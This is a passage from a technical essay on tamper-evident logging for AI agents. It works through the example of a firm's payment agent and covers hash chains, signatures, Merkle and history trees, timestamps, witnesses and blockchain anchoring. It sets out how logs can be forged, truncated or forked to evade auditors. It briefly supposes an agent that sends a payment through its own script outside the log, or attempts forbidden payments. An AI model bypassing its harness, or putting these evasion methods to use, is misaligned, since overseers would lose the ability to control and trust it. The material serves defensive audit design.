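The firm's claim is also about the policy check rather than the model. The check is a short program, so proving that it ran correctly is far easier than proving the same of a language model. But an auditor can simply rerun the check, so a proof is mainly useful when the input has to stay secret. Neither a proof nor a rerun shows that the check took place before the payment. Song notes that a provider can recompute a valid trace afterwards. The firm could likewise produce 400 valid proofs on 30 September for payments made weeks earlier.

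### Governance mechanisms on AI chips

Other proposals would have AI chips themselves produce the evidence. Petrie and Aarne (2025), in *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, describe an added processor that monitors a chip's work and checks it against agreed rules, inside an enclosure that reveals tampering or disables the chip. They estimate that chips with this processor would take 3.7 to 7.9 years to displace older ones in frontier AI development, counted from when a manufacturer starts work, although add-on parts could come sooner. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, rates this design as still needing research and development, along with on-chip counters of computation, remote off-switches, and attestation strong enough to resist a state. He rates attestation that builds on existing commercial processors as "near-term", and the mechanisms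 he calls deployable now are mostly administrative, such as cloud billing records, inspections and export controls. Most of these proposals concern how much computing power a developer uses and for what, so even a finished version wouldn't show whether a firm checked a payment.

### Owning an HSM or renting a key

An HSM mainly supplies one of the six properties, proof of who signed. It also adds a little to the integrity that any signature gives, because an intruder who has lost access can't alter an old entry and sign it again. It doesn't help show that all readers see the same log, that the log is complete, that the right software ran, or that an entry is true.

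A rented key service gives the firm most of the protection of owning a hardware security module. An intruder can't copy the key, and the firm can restrict who uses it. Owning the device mainly adds independence from the cloud provider, whose staff and software the firm otherwise depends on to use its key. That independence is worth paying for when the key is the attacker's main target, as it is for an authority that issues certificates to others. It adds little for the purchasing firm, which already runs its agent on the provider's machines, because a provider that wanted to cheat could interfere with the harness without needing the key.

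Renting can even be better for the auditor, because the provider of a key service keeps its own record of each signature, whereas a firm that owns an HSM also administers the device's logs. If the harness signs one checkpoint a minute, the provider should record 43,200 signatures in September. A count of 43,950 would show that somebody had signed 750 extra times, perhaps to replace part of the log. But the $26,000 payment would not change the count, because it never reached the log.

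## Signed and hash-chained logs

If the firm signs each log entry separately, an auditor can detect a changed entry, because its signature no longer matches, but not a missing one. An administrator could delete the entry for a $48,000 payment along with its signature, and the other 999,999 entries would still verify. A hash chain exposes most such deletions, because each entry's hash depends on every entry before it.

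Few products for recording agents do even this. Seyedkazemi Ardebili (2026), in *NovaFabric*, surveyed the documentation of eleven tracing tools in June and found none that makes stored records tamper-evident. The survey was part of the case for a rival system. Still, the gap isn't due to technical difficulty. Zorz (2026), in *Halo-record*, describes a free Python package that keeps a hash-chained log of an agent's actions after a developer adds one line of code.

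### Building the chain

Write $e_i$ for entry $i$ and start from a fixed value $h_0$, such as 32 zero bytes. For each new entry the harness computes

$$h_i = H(h_{i-1} \,\|\, e_i)$$

and stores $h_i$ beside the entry. The latest hash then depends on every entry so far, so one signature on it covers the whole log. The harness can sign once a minute instead of once per entry.

A hash is computed from an entry's exact bytes, so it changes if a database reorders the fields or saves a payment of 48000 as 48000.0. The auditor then gets a false alarm even though the payment is the same. The software therefore needs one fixed way of turning an entry into bytes. Bindschaedler and colleagues' Agent Flight Recorder uses a compact binary format with strict ordering rules. *Identity-Bound Governance Under Execution Uncertainty* (Fernandez, 2026) uses a standard form of JSON with sorted fields.

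The contents of each entry also matter. The Agent Flight Recorder stores the proposed action, the policy check with its version, any human approval, what actually ran and what changed. It also stores the documents the agent had read, the versions of the code, and who delegated the task. In one simulated investigation, a text search of a plain log for the relevant policy check returned 79 matches, of which one was right, and hash-chaining the log would not have improved the search. A search on the structured fields returned only the right match.

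Bindschaedler and colleagues chain short records that each hold only a hash of an event's content, and they can store the content separately, encrypted. The firm could give its auditor all 1,000,000 records and the keys to just the 400 large payments. But the recorder derives each event's key from a batch key, so anyone who obtains the batch key, for instance through a court order, can read the whole batch.

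### Three payments worked by hand

SHA-256 is too laborious to compute on paper, so take a toy hash that produces numbers below 97:

$$h_i = (10\,h_{i-1} + a_i)^2 \bmod 97.$$

Here $a_i$ is the payment in thousands of dollars, and "mod 97" means the remainder after division by 97. The chaining works the same way as with SHA-256, but it is easy to find two payments with the same toy hash, while nobody knows how to find two inputs with the same SHA-256 hash.

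The harness logs payments of $12,000, $48,000 and $15,000, starting from $h_0 = 0$. The first gives $12^2 = 144$, which leaves a remainder of 47 when divided by 97. The second gives $(470 + 48)^2 = 268{,}324$, which leaves 22. The third gives $(220 + 15)^2 = 55{,}225$, which leaves 32. The harness signs each hash as it computes it, so the file contains genuine signatures on 47, 22 and 32.

Now suppose someone wants the $48,000 payment to look like $9,000, or wants the last payment to disappear. Whether a reader notices depends on what the reader checks and has kept:

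| Change to the log | Reader checks only the hashes | Reader also checks the signatures | Reader also kept the hash 32 from earlier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entry 2 becomes $9,000, hashes left alone | detected | detected | detected |
| Entry 2 becomes $9,000, later hashes recomputed | missed | detected | detected |
| Entry 3 deleted | missed | missed | detected |
| Entry 2 becomes $9,000, hashes recomputed and signed again with the firm's key | missed | missed | detected |

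With $9,000 in entry 2, the hash becomes $(470 + 9)^2 \bmod 97 = 36$, but the file still has 22. Anyone who recomputes the chain will notice the mismatch. A forger could make the chain consistent again by also replacing the 22 with 36 and the final 32 with 72. But the forger can't sign 36 or 72 without the key, so anyone who checks the signatures will detect the change.

Someone can delete the last entry without forging anything. The file then ends with the $48,000 payment, the hash 22 and a genuine signature on 22, as it did before the third payment. Deleting entry 2 would have failed, because the third payment's hash would then be computed from 47 and come out as 0, which doesn't match the recorded hash.

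Someone with the firm's key can write the chain 47, 36, 72 and sign all of it, and nothing in the new file shows that another version existed. Only a reader who kept the old hash, 32, will notice. If the reader also kept the signature on 32, they have two hashes for the same position, both signed with the firm's key, and can show them to a court. Without that signature, the firm can deny having sent 32.

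Halo-record's hash chain uses no key, so anyone can check it, but anyone with access to the file can also rebuild it. Zorz points out that an operator can delete the entries for an embarrassing day, recompute the hashes and still have a consistent file.

### Shared keys and public keys

Some logs use an HMAC, a hash computed from a secret key and the data, instead of a signature. The reader checks it by recomputing it with the same key, so anyone who can check an HMAC can also forge one.

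This may be acceptable for the firm's own security team, since the people who write the log and the people who check it are on the same side. It causes trouble with an outside auditor. Suppose the firm gives the auditor the key, and they later disagree about whether the check on 3 September returned "allow" or "deny". Each can produce a log with valid codes, and a court can't tell who wrote which version. If the firm signs the log instead, the auditor needs only the public key to check it. The public key can't produce signatures, so a valid signature must come from someone with the firm's private key.

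Another arrangement gives the secret to a trusted server, which checks the log on the reader's behalf. *A New Approach to Secure Logging*, by Ma and Tsudik, proposes that the logging machine compute two codes over the log from different starting keys. The reader gets one key and can check the first code alone, while only the server can check the second. A reader who alters the log can recompute only the first code to match. The server could still forge both, so this helps only if everybody trusts the server.

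Fernandez's system uses both signatures and HMACs. When an agent has halted and a person must decide whether it may resume, that person signs the decision and the system's evidence together, using a private key that the system doesn't have. The system stores these signed decisions in a log chained with HMACs. Someone who steals the HMAC key can't forge an approval, but can remove one from the log and recompute the HMACs after it.

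Signatures don't prevent a valid decision from being reused either. Fernandez submitted one signed decision 1,000 times within the five minutes it was valid. The verifier accepted all 1,000 when it kept no record of decisions it had already received, but only one when it kept a list of their unique identifiers. A payment log needs the same precaution, or a single genuine "allow" could cover two payments of the same amount to the same payee.

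### Keys that the harness erases

A key that the harness can use is also a key that an intruder in the harness can use. In 1998, Schneier and Kelsey, in *Cryptographic Support for Secure Logs on Untrusted Machines*, found a way to protect the older entries anyway. The machine uses a new key for every entry and destroys the old one. In simplified form,

$$K_{i+1} = H(K_i).$$

The harness computes an HMAC of $h_i$ with $K_i$, derives $K_{i+1}$ by hashing $K_i$, and erases $K_i$. Nobody can reverse the hash function in practice, so stealing the current key doesn't help anyone forge earlier entries. This property is called forward security. A trusted machine elsewhere keeps the first key and can compute every later one to check the log.

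Suppose the intruder of 20 September arrives just after the harness has written entry 640,000 and changed its key. The intruder finds $K_{640,001}$ and can write whatever entries come next. To change entry 80,000, written on 3 September, the intruder would need $K_{80,000}$, which no longer exists. In the full scheme, the machine also encrypts each entry with a key derived in the same way, so the intruder can't read the earlier entries.

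The protection depends on the harness erasing its keys, which Schneier and Kelsey assume it can do. On a rented virtual machine, a backup or memory snapshot might preserve an early key, and anyone who obtained that key could forge the log entries after it.

Ma and Tsudik found two weaknesses. One is that an intruder can cut off the end of the log, where evidence of the break-in is likely to be. The remaining entries still have valid codes, and the trusted machine may not know how many entries to expect. In Schneier and Kelsey's scheme, the logging machine writes a closing entry when it finishes a log, but a log still in use doesn't have one yet. This firm could soon notice the cut, because the intruder lacks the key for the next position in the shortened log. The log must either stop there, so that an agent that normally makes 23 calls a minute appears to have gone silent, or continue with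 invalid codes. If the key never changed, the intruder could continue the log from the cut with valid codes.

The other weakness is that a reader who checks only the newest code will accept a forged log. The intruder changes entry 80,000 and recomputes all the hashes after it, but leaves the old codes, which are now wrong. When the harness writes entry 640,001, the intruder gives it a correct code over the rewritten chain. The trusted machine detects the forgery only if it checks every code separately. An ordinary signature on the latest hash has the same problem if the intruder can use the signing key.

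Ma and Tsudik's remedy combines each entry's code into a single running code and erases the separate ones. To shorten the log undetected, the intruder would need the running code from several entries ago, which the machine has overwritten. However, a reader who wants to check one payment must check the whole log. Keeping the separate codes would avoid that, but it would also let the intruder compute the running code for a shorter log unless the scheme included a further safeguard.

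None of this constrains a dishonest firm. Its engineers run the harness when it creates the first key, and if they keep a copy, they can compute every later key and rewrite the month's log. *Interesting bit of a quote* (Travis H., 2006) reproduces a message in which Kelsey warns that such logs work only if the logging machine is trustworthy when it writes them. He also credits Jason Holt with extending the idea to digital signatures, which removes the need to share a secret with whoever checks the log.

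### Short proofs from a growing log

Proving that one entry is in a hash-chained log can take a lot of data. If the auditor asks about entry 500,000 out of 1,000,000, the firm has to supply each of the 500,000 later entries, or a hash of each, so that the auditor can compute the final hash. Even with 32-byte hashes in place of the entries, that comes to 16 MB. A Merkle tree over the same entries needs only 20 hashes, or 640 bytes.

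The gap between chain and tree proof sizes widens as logs grow. For *Efficient Data Structures for Tamper-Evident Logging* (2009), Crosby and Wallach built a tree over 80 million events and could prove that any one of them was present with about 3 KB of data, while a chain would have needed 800 MB on average. In an agent log of 10,000 entries, *Right to History* measured proofs of 14 hashes, or 448 bytes.

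An ordinary Merkle tree covers a fixed set of entries, but a log keeps growing, and its root changes with each new entry. An auditor with one root from Monday and another from Tuesday can't tell from the roots alone whether Tuesday's log only adds entries or also changes old ones. Crosby and Wallach designed their *history tree* to settle this with a short proof.

Suppose Monday's log has three entries and Tuesday's has seven. The firm sends the auditor five hashes, covering entries 1 and 2 together, entry 3, entry 4, entries 5 and 6 together, and entry 7. The auditor combines the first two hashes, with a fixed marker in the empty places, and should get Monday's root. Combining all five should give Tuesday's root. If both match, the auditor knows, without seeing any entries, that the first three are the same in both logs, because the same hashes went into both calculations.

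This works because once a branch of the tree is full, its hash never changes. For the firm's log of up to $2^{20}$ entries, such a proof needs at most 40 hashes, or 1,280 bytes. If the firm sent a checkpoint on 10 September and then altered an entry from 3 September, it could not produce a valid proof linking that checkpoint to a later one.

An auditor can also use a history tree to find the payments above $10,000 in the log, which matters a great deal for the payment claim. Crosby and Wallach label each branch with a summary of what is under it, and include the label in the hash. If the label is the largest payment in the branch, the auditor can start at the root and skip every branch whose largest payment is $10,000 or less. The firm hands over the 400 large payments and the labels of the skipped branches, and the auditor can confirm that the list includes every payment labeled as large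 in the log.

The harness supplies the labels, though, and might label a $48,000 payment as $9,000. The auditor would find the false label only by opening that entry, so the auditor needs to spot-check some of the payments labeled as small.

Crosby and Wallach point out that if the party keeping the log knows nobody will check a particular checkpoint, it can tamper with the entries that checkpoint covers. In their design, the programs that submit events therefore pass each signed checkpoint to an auditor immediately. The design assumes that at least one auditor is honest and that those programs submit events correctly. In the firm's case, the harness both submits the events and keeps the log, so an auditor who adopts the design gets the short proofs but not the separation of roles that Crosby and Wallach intended.

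### What the tamper tests found

Bindschaedler and colleagues tested what each layer of the Agent Flight Recorder adds. They generated a log of 10,000 events and attacked it in four ways: editing an event, deleting one, reordering events, and forking the log into two versions with a common beginning. They tried each attack at ten positions, eight spread through the log and two at its very end.

| Attack | Plain log | Hash chain | Chain with Merkle batches | Full system, with batch roots on a public blockchain |
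|---|---|---|---|---|
| Edit | 0% | 90% | 100% | 100% |
| Delete | 0% | 90% | 100% | 100% |
| Reorder | 0% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Fork | 0% | 0% | 0% | 100% |

There were no false alarms. The 90% means that tampering was detected at nine of ten positions. The miss was the last event, which has no successor whose hash would expose the change. Over all 10,000 positions a chain would miss only that one, but an intruder who has just broken in is especially likely to want to remove the newest event. The test therefore doesn't show that an intruder has a one-in-ten chance of getting away with tampering.

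The chain's score also depends on the attacker changing an event without recomputing the later hashes. An attacker who recomputed them, as with the forged $9,000 payment, would have evaded detection by the unsigned chain at every position.

The perfect scores for detecting edits and deletions with Merkle batches rest on a similar assumption. After every 100 events, the recorder builds a tree and stores the events' hashes in it. The verifier later checks each event against its stored hash, so it can catch a change even to the last event. But an intruder who controls the machine can also recompute the stored hashes and roots, which hides the change unless the firm has copied them elsewhere. Bindschaedler and colleagues acknowledge that detecting a shortened log after a break-in requires copies kept off the machine.

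The length of the test log also helped, because its 10,000 events exactly filled 100 batches of 100 and left none in an unfinished batch. In a running log, up to 99 of the newest events are waiting for their batch to fill. The firm's agent takes a little over four minutes to make 100 calls, which is long enough for an intruder to remove the latest few events.

Both branches of a forked log are internally consistent, so a verifier with only one of them cannot detect the fork. The full system detected the forks because the original branch's roots were already on a blockchain that the recorder did not control.

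Fernandez ran a narrower test on the log chained with HMACs. Each log had ten entries. The attacker changed a field in a middle entry, deleted the middle entry, swapped the first two entries, replaced an HMAC with random characters, or forged the first entry's HMAC and copied the forgery into the second entry to keep the links intact. Fernandez repeated each attack 100 times, and the verifier detected all 500.

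The attacker in this test didn't have the HMAC key. An attacker with the key could have recomputed all the codes, and the chain would have exposed none of these changes. The altered field would still have been caught, because it was part of the evidence a person had signed, but nothing in the file would have shown that a decision was missing. Fernandez also didn't test deleting the last entry, the one deletion that leaves a chain intact. The 500 trials are weaker evidence than they sound, because a correct HMAC check will reject the same kind of forgery every time. The test is good evidence that the software does its checks properly, but it doesn't measure how well the log would survive a real break-in, where the intruder would look for the key.

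### Protection starts when the harness writes the entry

A hash chain protects the harness's entries from the time it writes them, though in practice protection often starts later. Seyedkazemi Ardebili's NovaFabric, for example, signs events away from the machine that runs the agent, so that signing doesn't slow the agent down. Until a collector picks them up, the events wait unsigned in local storage, where an intruder can still change them. If that storage fills up, NovaFabric drops or summarises events to avoid stalling the agent. This is sensible for a million lookups, but for the 400 large payments the firm would do better to hold each payment until the harness has written the log entry for it.

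An entry in a well-built log may also be less informative than it appears. In the system *Right to History* describes, the agent runs a command itself and then submits hashes of the input and output. The recorder checks that the hashes have the right format, but not that they correspond to a real input and output. It also doesn't log actions it refuses, so if an agent tried fifty forbidden payments before making a permitted one, an auditor would see no sign of the forbidden attempts in the log.

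As with an HSM, whoever controls the signing key can sign a false record, and Seyedkazemi Ardebili concedes that no later check in NovaFabric will detect it.

The harness also supplies the timestamps in the entries. The chain fixes their order but not when the harness wrote them, so a firm that invents its 400 checks at the end of the month can still give them a valid chain and valid signatures.

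## Timestamps, public logs and witnesses outside the operator

A firm that holds its own signing key can rewrite a month of its log, and only someone who kept an earlier signed hash can prove that it did. The firm therefore has to give these signed hashes, called checkpoints, to an outside party as it writes the log.

Checkpoints are tiny. The example in *Transparency Log Cosignatures*, a specification from a community project called C2SP, has three lines giving the log's name, number of entries and root hash, followed by signatures. Once an outsider holds a checkpoint, neither the firm nor an intruder can change the entries it covers without detection.

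The auditor could be that outsider and receive the checkpoints by email. But an insurer or a court examining the evidence two years later may not want to rely on the auditor's mailbox. The firm can instead use a timestamping authority, a public log, a group of witnesses or a blockchain.

### The exposure window

A checkpoint doesn't protect entries that the harness writes after it. The exposure window is the time during which new entries lack this protection:

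$$W = N \times \Delta,$$

where $N$ is the number of events per checkpoint and $\Delta$ is the average interval between events. Bindschaedler and colleagues use the same formula for their Agent Flight Recorder. A 30-day month has 2,592,000 seconds, so the firm's agent makes a call every 2.6 seconds on average.

| Calls per checkpoint | Exposure window | Large payments in the window, on average |
|---|---|---|
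| 10 | 26 seconds | 0.004 |
| 23 | 1 minute | 0.009 |
| 100 | 4.3 minutes | 0.04 |
| 1,000 | 43 minutes | 0.4 |

The average can mislead, because a batch of 100 calls might take hours to fill if the agent is nearly idle at night. In a separate log for the 400 large payments, a batch of 100 would stay open for seven and a half days, because the agent makes one such payment every 108 minutes. The firm should therefore send checkpoints at fixed intervals, say once a minute, however few entries there are. *The Checkpointed Local Log (CLL)* (Mih, 2026) also requires the operator to declare a maximum interval, so that outsiders can notice a missing checkpoint. The outsider's response time adds a little to the window.

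Checkpoints stop a dishonest firm from inventing 400 checks on 30 September and dating them through the month. The firm has to write each false entry within about a minute of the time shown on it, before it knows which payments anyone will question. That rules out most cover-ups after the fact, but checkpoints would not catch a small program that writes "allow" beside every payment.

Checkpoints can also help show that a check came before the payment, which neither a rerun nor a proof of computation can do. The firm would hold each large payment until an outsider had confirmed a checkpoint containing the "allow" entry. The outsider's timestamp would then be earlier than the bank's. With about 13 such payments a day, a delay of a minute or so should be tolerable.

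### Timestamps from an authority

RFC 3161 is the internet standard for trusted timestamps. The firm's software hashes a checkpoint and sends the hash to a timestamping authority, which adds the current time, signs the two together and returns the result as a token. Anyone with the authority's certificate can check the token later without contacting the authority. The token shows that the checkpoint existed by the stated time.

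The reader has to trust the authority's clock and key. Syta, Tamas and colleagues point out in *Keeping Authorities "Honest or Bust" with Decentralized Witness Cosigning* (2015) that anyone who steals the key can forge a backdated timestamp for any document.

A more practical weakness is that the authority doesn't compare one hash with the next. A dishonest firm could keep two logs from 1 September, one with "allow" for the $48,000 payment and one with "deny", and have both timestamped every minute. In October it could show the auditor whichever log suits it, and every token would be genuine. Timestamps therefore expose a rewrite the firm thinks of later, but they don't expose one it prepared in advance unless the auditor collects the checkpoints during the month.

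*Mandato* would have its gateway timestamp the Merkle roots of its log of "permit" and "deny" decisions in this way. The target is *qualified* timestamps, which come from providers with a special status under the EU's eIDAS regulation. *Mandato* prefers these because eIDAS would give the checkpoints a presumption of integrity, so anyone disputing the firm's log would have to show that the data had changed.

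That could help a lot in a European court, but it doesn't prove that the entries are true. A qualified provider doesn't compare successive hashes either, so a firm with two logs could get the presumption for both. Mandato acknowledges that an operator can suppress entries before they reach a checkpoint, and suggests shorter intervals between checkpoints or countersigning. The qualified services are still planned, and the paper reports no measurements yet.

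### Certificate Transparency

A public log can expose a second version of a history because everyone can see the log's contents. The model for such logs is Certificate Transparency, which began as a response to a weakness in web security. Browsers trust hundreds of authorities to certify which key belongs to which website, and any of these authorities can issue a certificate for any site. Syta and colleagues cite thefts at two of the authorities, DigiNotar and Comodo, that let attackers impersonate popular sites.

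Under Certificate Transparency, public append-only logs record certificates in Merkle trees. A website's owner can watch the logs for certificates they never requested. The log operator doesn't need to know which certificates are genuine, because the owner knows and has a reason to check.

A log of the firm's payments couldn't work this way, because publishing it would reveal suppliers and prices, and few strangers could recognise a false entry anyway. The firm could instead publish only the log's checkpoints, using a general-purpose public log because certificate logs accept only certificates. The auditor and the insurer could then look up the same series of checkpoints, and both would see any second version published under the same name.

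The auditor and the insurer would have to trust the public log's operator, though, who could show each of them a different version. Seyedkazemi Ardebili notes that Certificate Transparency recognises this danger and calls for readers to compare the checkpoints they receive, but leaves the method to future work. Syta and colleagues describe how an attacker could steal the keys of one certificate authority and two logs, then show false logs only to chosen victims.

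Public logs don't run forever. Let's Encrypt, a large certificate authority, has retired its logs built to the original standard, according to its *Certificate Transparency (CT) Logs*. So a firm that must keep records for years should store its own copies of the proofs.

### What a witness checks

A log witness closes the gap that a timestamping authority leaves open, because it remembers what it signed before. The procedure in *tlog witness*, another C2SP specification, is short:

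1. The firm's log produces a new checkpoint and sends it to each witness, with a consistency proof from the witness's last checkpoint. This is the same short proof that links Monday's tree to Tuesday's.
2. The witness checks the proof against the latest checkpoint it has recorded for that log.
3. If the new log only adds entries, the witness returns a signature with the current time. Otherwise it refuses.
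4. The firm attaches the signatures to the checkpoint, and an auditor can later check them offline.

If the firm with two logs gets an honest witness to sign a checkpoint covering the "deny" entry, that witness won't sign a conflicting checkpoint with "allow" in the same place. *tlog checkpoint* also forbids a log from signing two checkpoints that no consistency proof can link, so anyone who obtains both has evidence against the firm.

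Witnesses can also help the firm discover a break-in. If an intruder uses the firm's key to get a forged continuation of the log countersigned, the witness will refuse the firm's next genuine checkpoint. The same thing can happen by accident if a server crashes and the firm restores a backup that lacks the last few entries, because the next checkpoint will conflict with one the witness has already seen. The harness should therefore save entries durably before it sends a checkpoint that covers them.

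Mih's draft adapts witnessing to private logs like the firm's. The operator keeps the entries and sends out only checkpoints. The draft distinguishes a witness that only records or timestamps a checkpoint from one that checks continuity. It also requires the operator to name its witnesses, and a witness that the operator runs itself doesn't count. Mih published the draft in August 2026, and it has no standing as an internet standard so far.

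Of the two specifications, C2SP requires a witness to keep only the latest checkpoint, while Mih recommends keeping them all. The latest checkpoint is enough to block a rewrite of the log. But showing that an entry already existed on 3 September requires the countersigned checkpoint from that day, and under the C2SP rules the firm may have to keep that checkpoint itself.

The firm can mislead a log's readers without rewriting the log, by showing them an old checkpoint. On 30 September it might give the auditor the checkpoint of 10 September as its latest, hiding 20 days of entries. The signatures would be valid, and the firm would have signed nothing contradictory. Sigsum's *checkpoint timestamp continued* (2021), a design note from a public logging project, describes this attack and proposes a timestamp that witnesses check. The signatures in the C2SP procedure include the time, so the auditor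 can see how old the checkpoint is.

### How many signatures are enough

transparency.dev's *Can I Get A Witness (Network)?* explains that one witness is enough to show that a log only grows, provided that the reader trusts it. Showing that everyone sees the same log takes several, because a dishonest witness can sign two conflicting versions.

Suppose there are $n$ witnesses, of whom $f$ are dishonest, and readers accept a checkpoint with at least $k$ signatures. For two conflicting checkpoints to be accepted, the firm needs $2k$ signatures in total. Each honest witness signs at most one of the two, which gives at most $n-f$ signatures. Each dishonest witness can sign both, which adds $2f$. The firm can therefore collect at most

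$$(n-f) + 2f = n+f$$

signatures, and both versions can't be accepted if

$$k > \frac{n+f}{2}.$$

With five witnesses and one dishonest, $k$ must be greater than 3, so readers should require four signatures. A simple majority of three is not enough, because the dishonest witness can sign both versions while two honest witnesses see and sign one and the other two see and sign the other, giving each version three signatures. If readers require four, the firm needs eight signatures to get both versions accepted but can get only six. Four out of five is safe even with two dishonest witnesses, since the firm could then get only seven.

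A high threshold makes the log easier to stall. If two of the five witnesses are offline, the firm can't get four signatures. The log can keep going when all $f$ dishonest witnesses refuse to sign only if the remaining $n-f$ are enough to reach $k$. Together with the first condition, this means $n > 3f$. Four witnesses with a threshold of three are the smallest group that can meet both conditions with one dishonest member. Syta and colleagues refer to the same bound for a much larger group, in which up to 1,000 of more than 3,000 witnesses could collude without being able to rewrite history.

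If the aim is only to ensure that at least one honest witness saw a checkpoint, $f+1$ signatures are enough, or two if one witness is dishonest.

The derivation assumes that all readers use the same list of witnesses. If two readers trust entirely separate groups of witnesses, according to a message on the Sigsum mailing list, the log can show each group a different tree without anyone noticing, even if every witness is honest. The firm should therefore publish one list and one threshold before the start of the period its claims cover.

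Separate signatures from thousands of witnesses would be slow to collect and bulky to store. Syta and colleagues' protocol, CoSi, passes requests down a tree of witnesses and combines their answers into a single signature, typically under 100 bytes. On a test network with simulated delays of 200 milliseconds, 8,000 witnesses signed in about two seconds. Adding CoSi to a Certificate Transparency server took a 315-line code change. With only five witnesses, the firm doesn't need CoSi and can list their signatures one after another.

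### Finding independent witnesses

The software is ready, but independent organisations that run it as a dependable service are harder to find. As of April 2026, Google's TrustFabric team offered development and staging witnesses on a best-effort basis and was still preparing its production witness. IPng Networks, a small network operator, provides witnesses as a courtesy and promises on its *Certificate Transparency* page to support a testing witness until December 2029. Geomys' *The Navigli Staging Witness* describes a service that is monitored but doesn't alert anyone on call, and says users may well encounter bugs.

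A payment system shouldn't have to wait for volunteer witnesses, even though IPng's testing witness could handle the load. It accepts ten requests a second, and the firm would send one a minute. The firm could hold large payments only until a commercial timestamp arrives and let the witnesses sign when they are available. The timestamp would establish the time, and the later countersignatures would rule out a second version of the log.

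According to transparency.dev, custodians around the world hold 15 ArmoredWitness devices, which are small dedicated machines for countersigning. But TrustFabric operates the network and is the only organisation whose reputation backs it. If a fault or a dishonest update from TrustFabric could affect all 15 devices, they should count as one witness in the formula.

Google, IPng and Geomys would give the firm witnesses from three independent organisations. It could reach five by asking its insurer and a large customer to run witnesses too. Both have a direct interest in the firm keeping an honest log, and a witness needs only a small web service and one stored checkpoint per log.

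### Publication on a blockchain

A public blockchain keeps copies of a record on many computers that no single company controls. The Agent Flight Recorder keeps all event content inside the firm. For each batch of events, it sends the root and a link to the previous root to a small program on the blockchain, which stores them with the sender's address and the time.

Brömme (2026) explains in *A Black Box for Agentic Processes* that inclusion in a blockchain proves the hash existed by that time, but the event itself may have happened earlier. If several agents publish at once, fees and network delays can also change the order in which their hashes appear, so the log still needs its own sequence numbers.

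Publication also depends on the blockchain being available. Bindschaedler and colleagues suggest a cheaper secondary network built on top of Ethereum, but many such networks rely on a single computer to order transactions. If that computer goes down, the exposure window lengthens, but the roots already published are not damaged. The firm could also delay publication on purpose, and no one would notice unless they were watching for delays.

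The blockchain exposed every forked log in the tamper tests, but it held the only outside copy of the roots. An auditor who had received the same roots by email would have found the same mismatch. Bindschaedler and colleagues acknowledge that they did not test signed digests or timestamps as alternatives.

### Whom each method asks the reader to trust

Bindschaedler and colleagues compare five options for anchoring a log, including no anchoring. Here, a signed digest is a signed summary of the log that the operator gives to others.

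| Method | Whom or what the reader trusts | What the parties agree on first | What survives if the operator fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| No anchor | the operator | not applicable | nothing |
| Signed digest | the signing key | whose key counts | the digest, if the operator delivered it |
| Transparency log | the log's operator | which log to use | the record, if others have copies |
| Timestamping authority | the authority | which authority to use | the record, if others have copies |
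| Blockchain | that the blockchain keeps running | nothing, on their account | the published hash |

The comparison leaves out witnesses. Including them would change the row for transparency logs, because the reader would have to trust that at most $f$ of the $n$ witnesses are dishonest, instead of trusting one operator.

The claim in the last row, that only a blockchain needs no prior agreement, is too strong. Bindschaedler and colleagues themselves say that a reader must find out which blockchain program and sender address really belong to the firm, and that the firm has to publish these separately. Otherwise the trick with two logs works here too. The firm publishes the "allow" log from one address and the "deny" log from another. The blockchain confirms both histories, so after a dispute the firm can point to whichever address suits it.

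The parties must also agree on how an auditor will get the log entries, since an auditor can't use a hash without the data behind it. Bindschaedler and colleagues accept this and limit their claim to where the firm publishes its hashes. Even there, the table overstates the contrast, because a court can accept a token from a well-known timestamping authority that the two parties never discussed. The court may find that easier than judging whether a particular blockchain is reliable.

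A large public blockchain still has an advantage in the narrower case where two companies share no trusted intermediary, because it lets them avoid relying on any one organisation that could backdate a record. But the purchasing firm can name its log, its witnesses and its threshold in its contracts with customers. It would have to name a blockchain address in advance anyway, so naming witnesses is no extra burden.

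### SCITT and its profile for agents

SCITT (Supply Chain Integrity, Transparency and Trust) is an effort by the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF) to standardise such arrangements. RFC 9943 sets out its architecture. An issuer signs a statement and sends it to a transparency service, which checks it against a published registration policy, adds it to an append-only log and returns a signed receipt. A relying party can check the statement and the receipt without the issuer's help.

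*AI Agent Execution Profile of SCITT* (Emirdag, 2026), an individual draft from April, applies this to agents. The operator is the issuer, and an independent "evidence custodian" runs the transparency service. Each consequential action, including every payment, needs its own signed record with hashes of the agent's input and the outcome. The million lookups mostly wouldn't need one unless they touched regulated data.

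The custodian does more than a witness. It rejects a record if its signature is invalid, its sequence number doesn't follow the previous one, or its stated capture time is more than five minutes before submission. A firm therefore can't submit a record on 30 September and claim that it captured the event on 3 September.

Emirdag argues that a gap in the numbers would reveal suppressed records even if an intruder controlled the capture software. This works only for records that already have a number. The $26,000 payment that the agent sent through its own script never received one, so it would leave no gap.

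The draft also requires operators to keep signing keys in an HSM or an equally tamper-resistant environment. The purchasing firm might meet this with a rented key service, but not with a key in an ordinary file. Emirdag relies on the HSM partly to limit what a compromised capture program can do, but this is optimistic if the program can still obtain signatures from the device.

Emirdag acknowledges that the operator and the custodian can invent or remove records if they collude. Independent witnesses could countersign the custodian's log to make later changes detectable, but they couldn't recognise a record that the two had invented from the start. The firm could register only its checkpoints with a SCITT service, as Mih proposes. This would reveal less to the service, but an ordinary service wouldn't check continuity, so it would confirm only that the checkpoint existed and when.

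### A witness sees only hashes

The strongest complaint about witnesses is that they sign without knowing what they are signing. If the firm writes "allow" for a payment it never checked, or records the 9,900 pounds as dollars, five honest witnesses will still countersign the checkpoint that covers the entry. Mih tells operators not to present countersignatures as evidence that entries are accurate. In his draft he promises "completeness", but only in the sense that nothing has disappeared from the log since the operator added it. This doesn't show that every payment entered the log, or that the firm has no second log under another name.

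The firm can accept outside witnesses because they see only hashes. To judge a payment, a witness would need the invoice, the supplier's name and the price, and the firm would have to trust every witness with them. When it shares only hashes, the firm can use a competitor or a volunteer abroad as a witness. Checkpoints reveal only how many entries the log has and how often the firm updates it. If even that is sensitive, the firm can add dummy entries to disguise how busy its agent is.

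For the payment claim, this is a reasonable division of work. Witnesses can hold the firm to whatever it wrote in September, at almost no risk to confidentiality, but checking whether it was true requires someone who saw the payment, such as the bank.

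## Records written by a second party

The firm does not control what appears on its bank statement, so the statement can show a payment that the harness never logged. But the bank does not see the agent's lookups or the policy check.

An independent recorder is a party or process outside the harness that keeps its own record of the agent's traffic or effects. The bank is one for payments, and the firm can add others for the agent's other actions.

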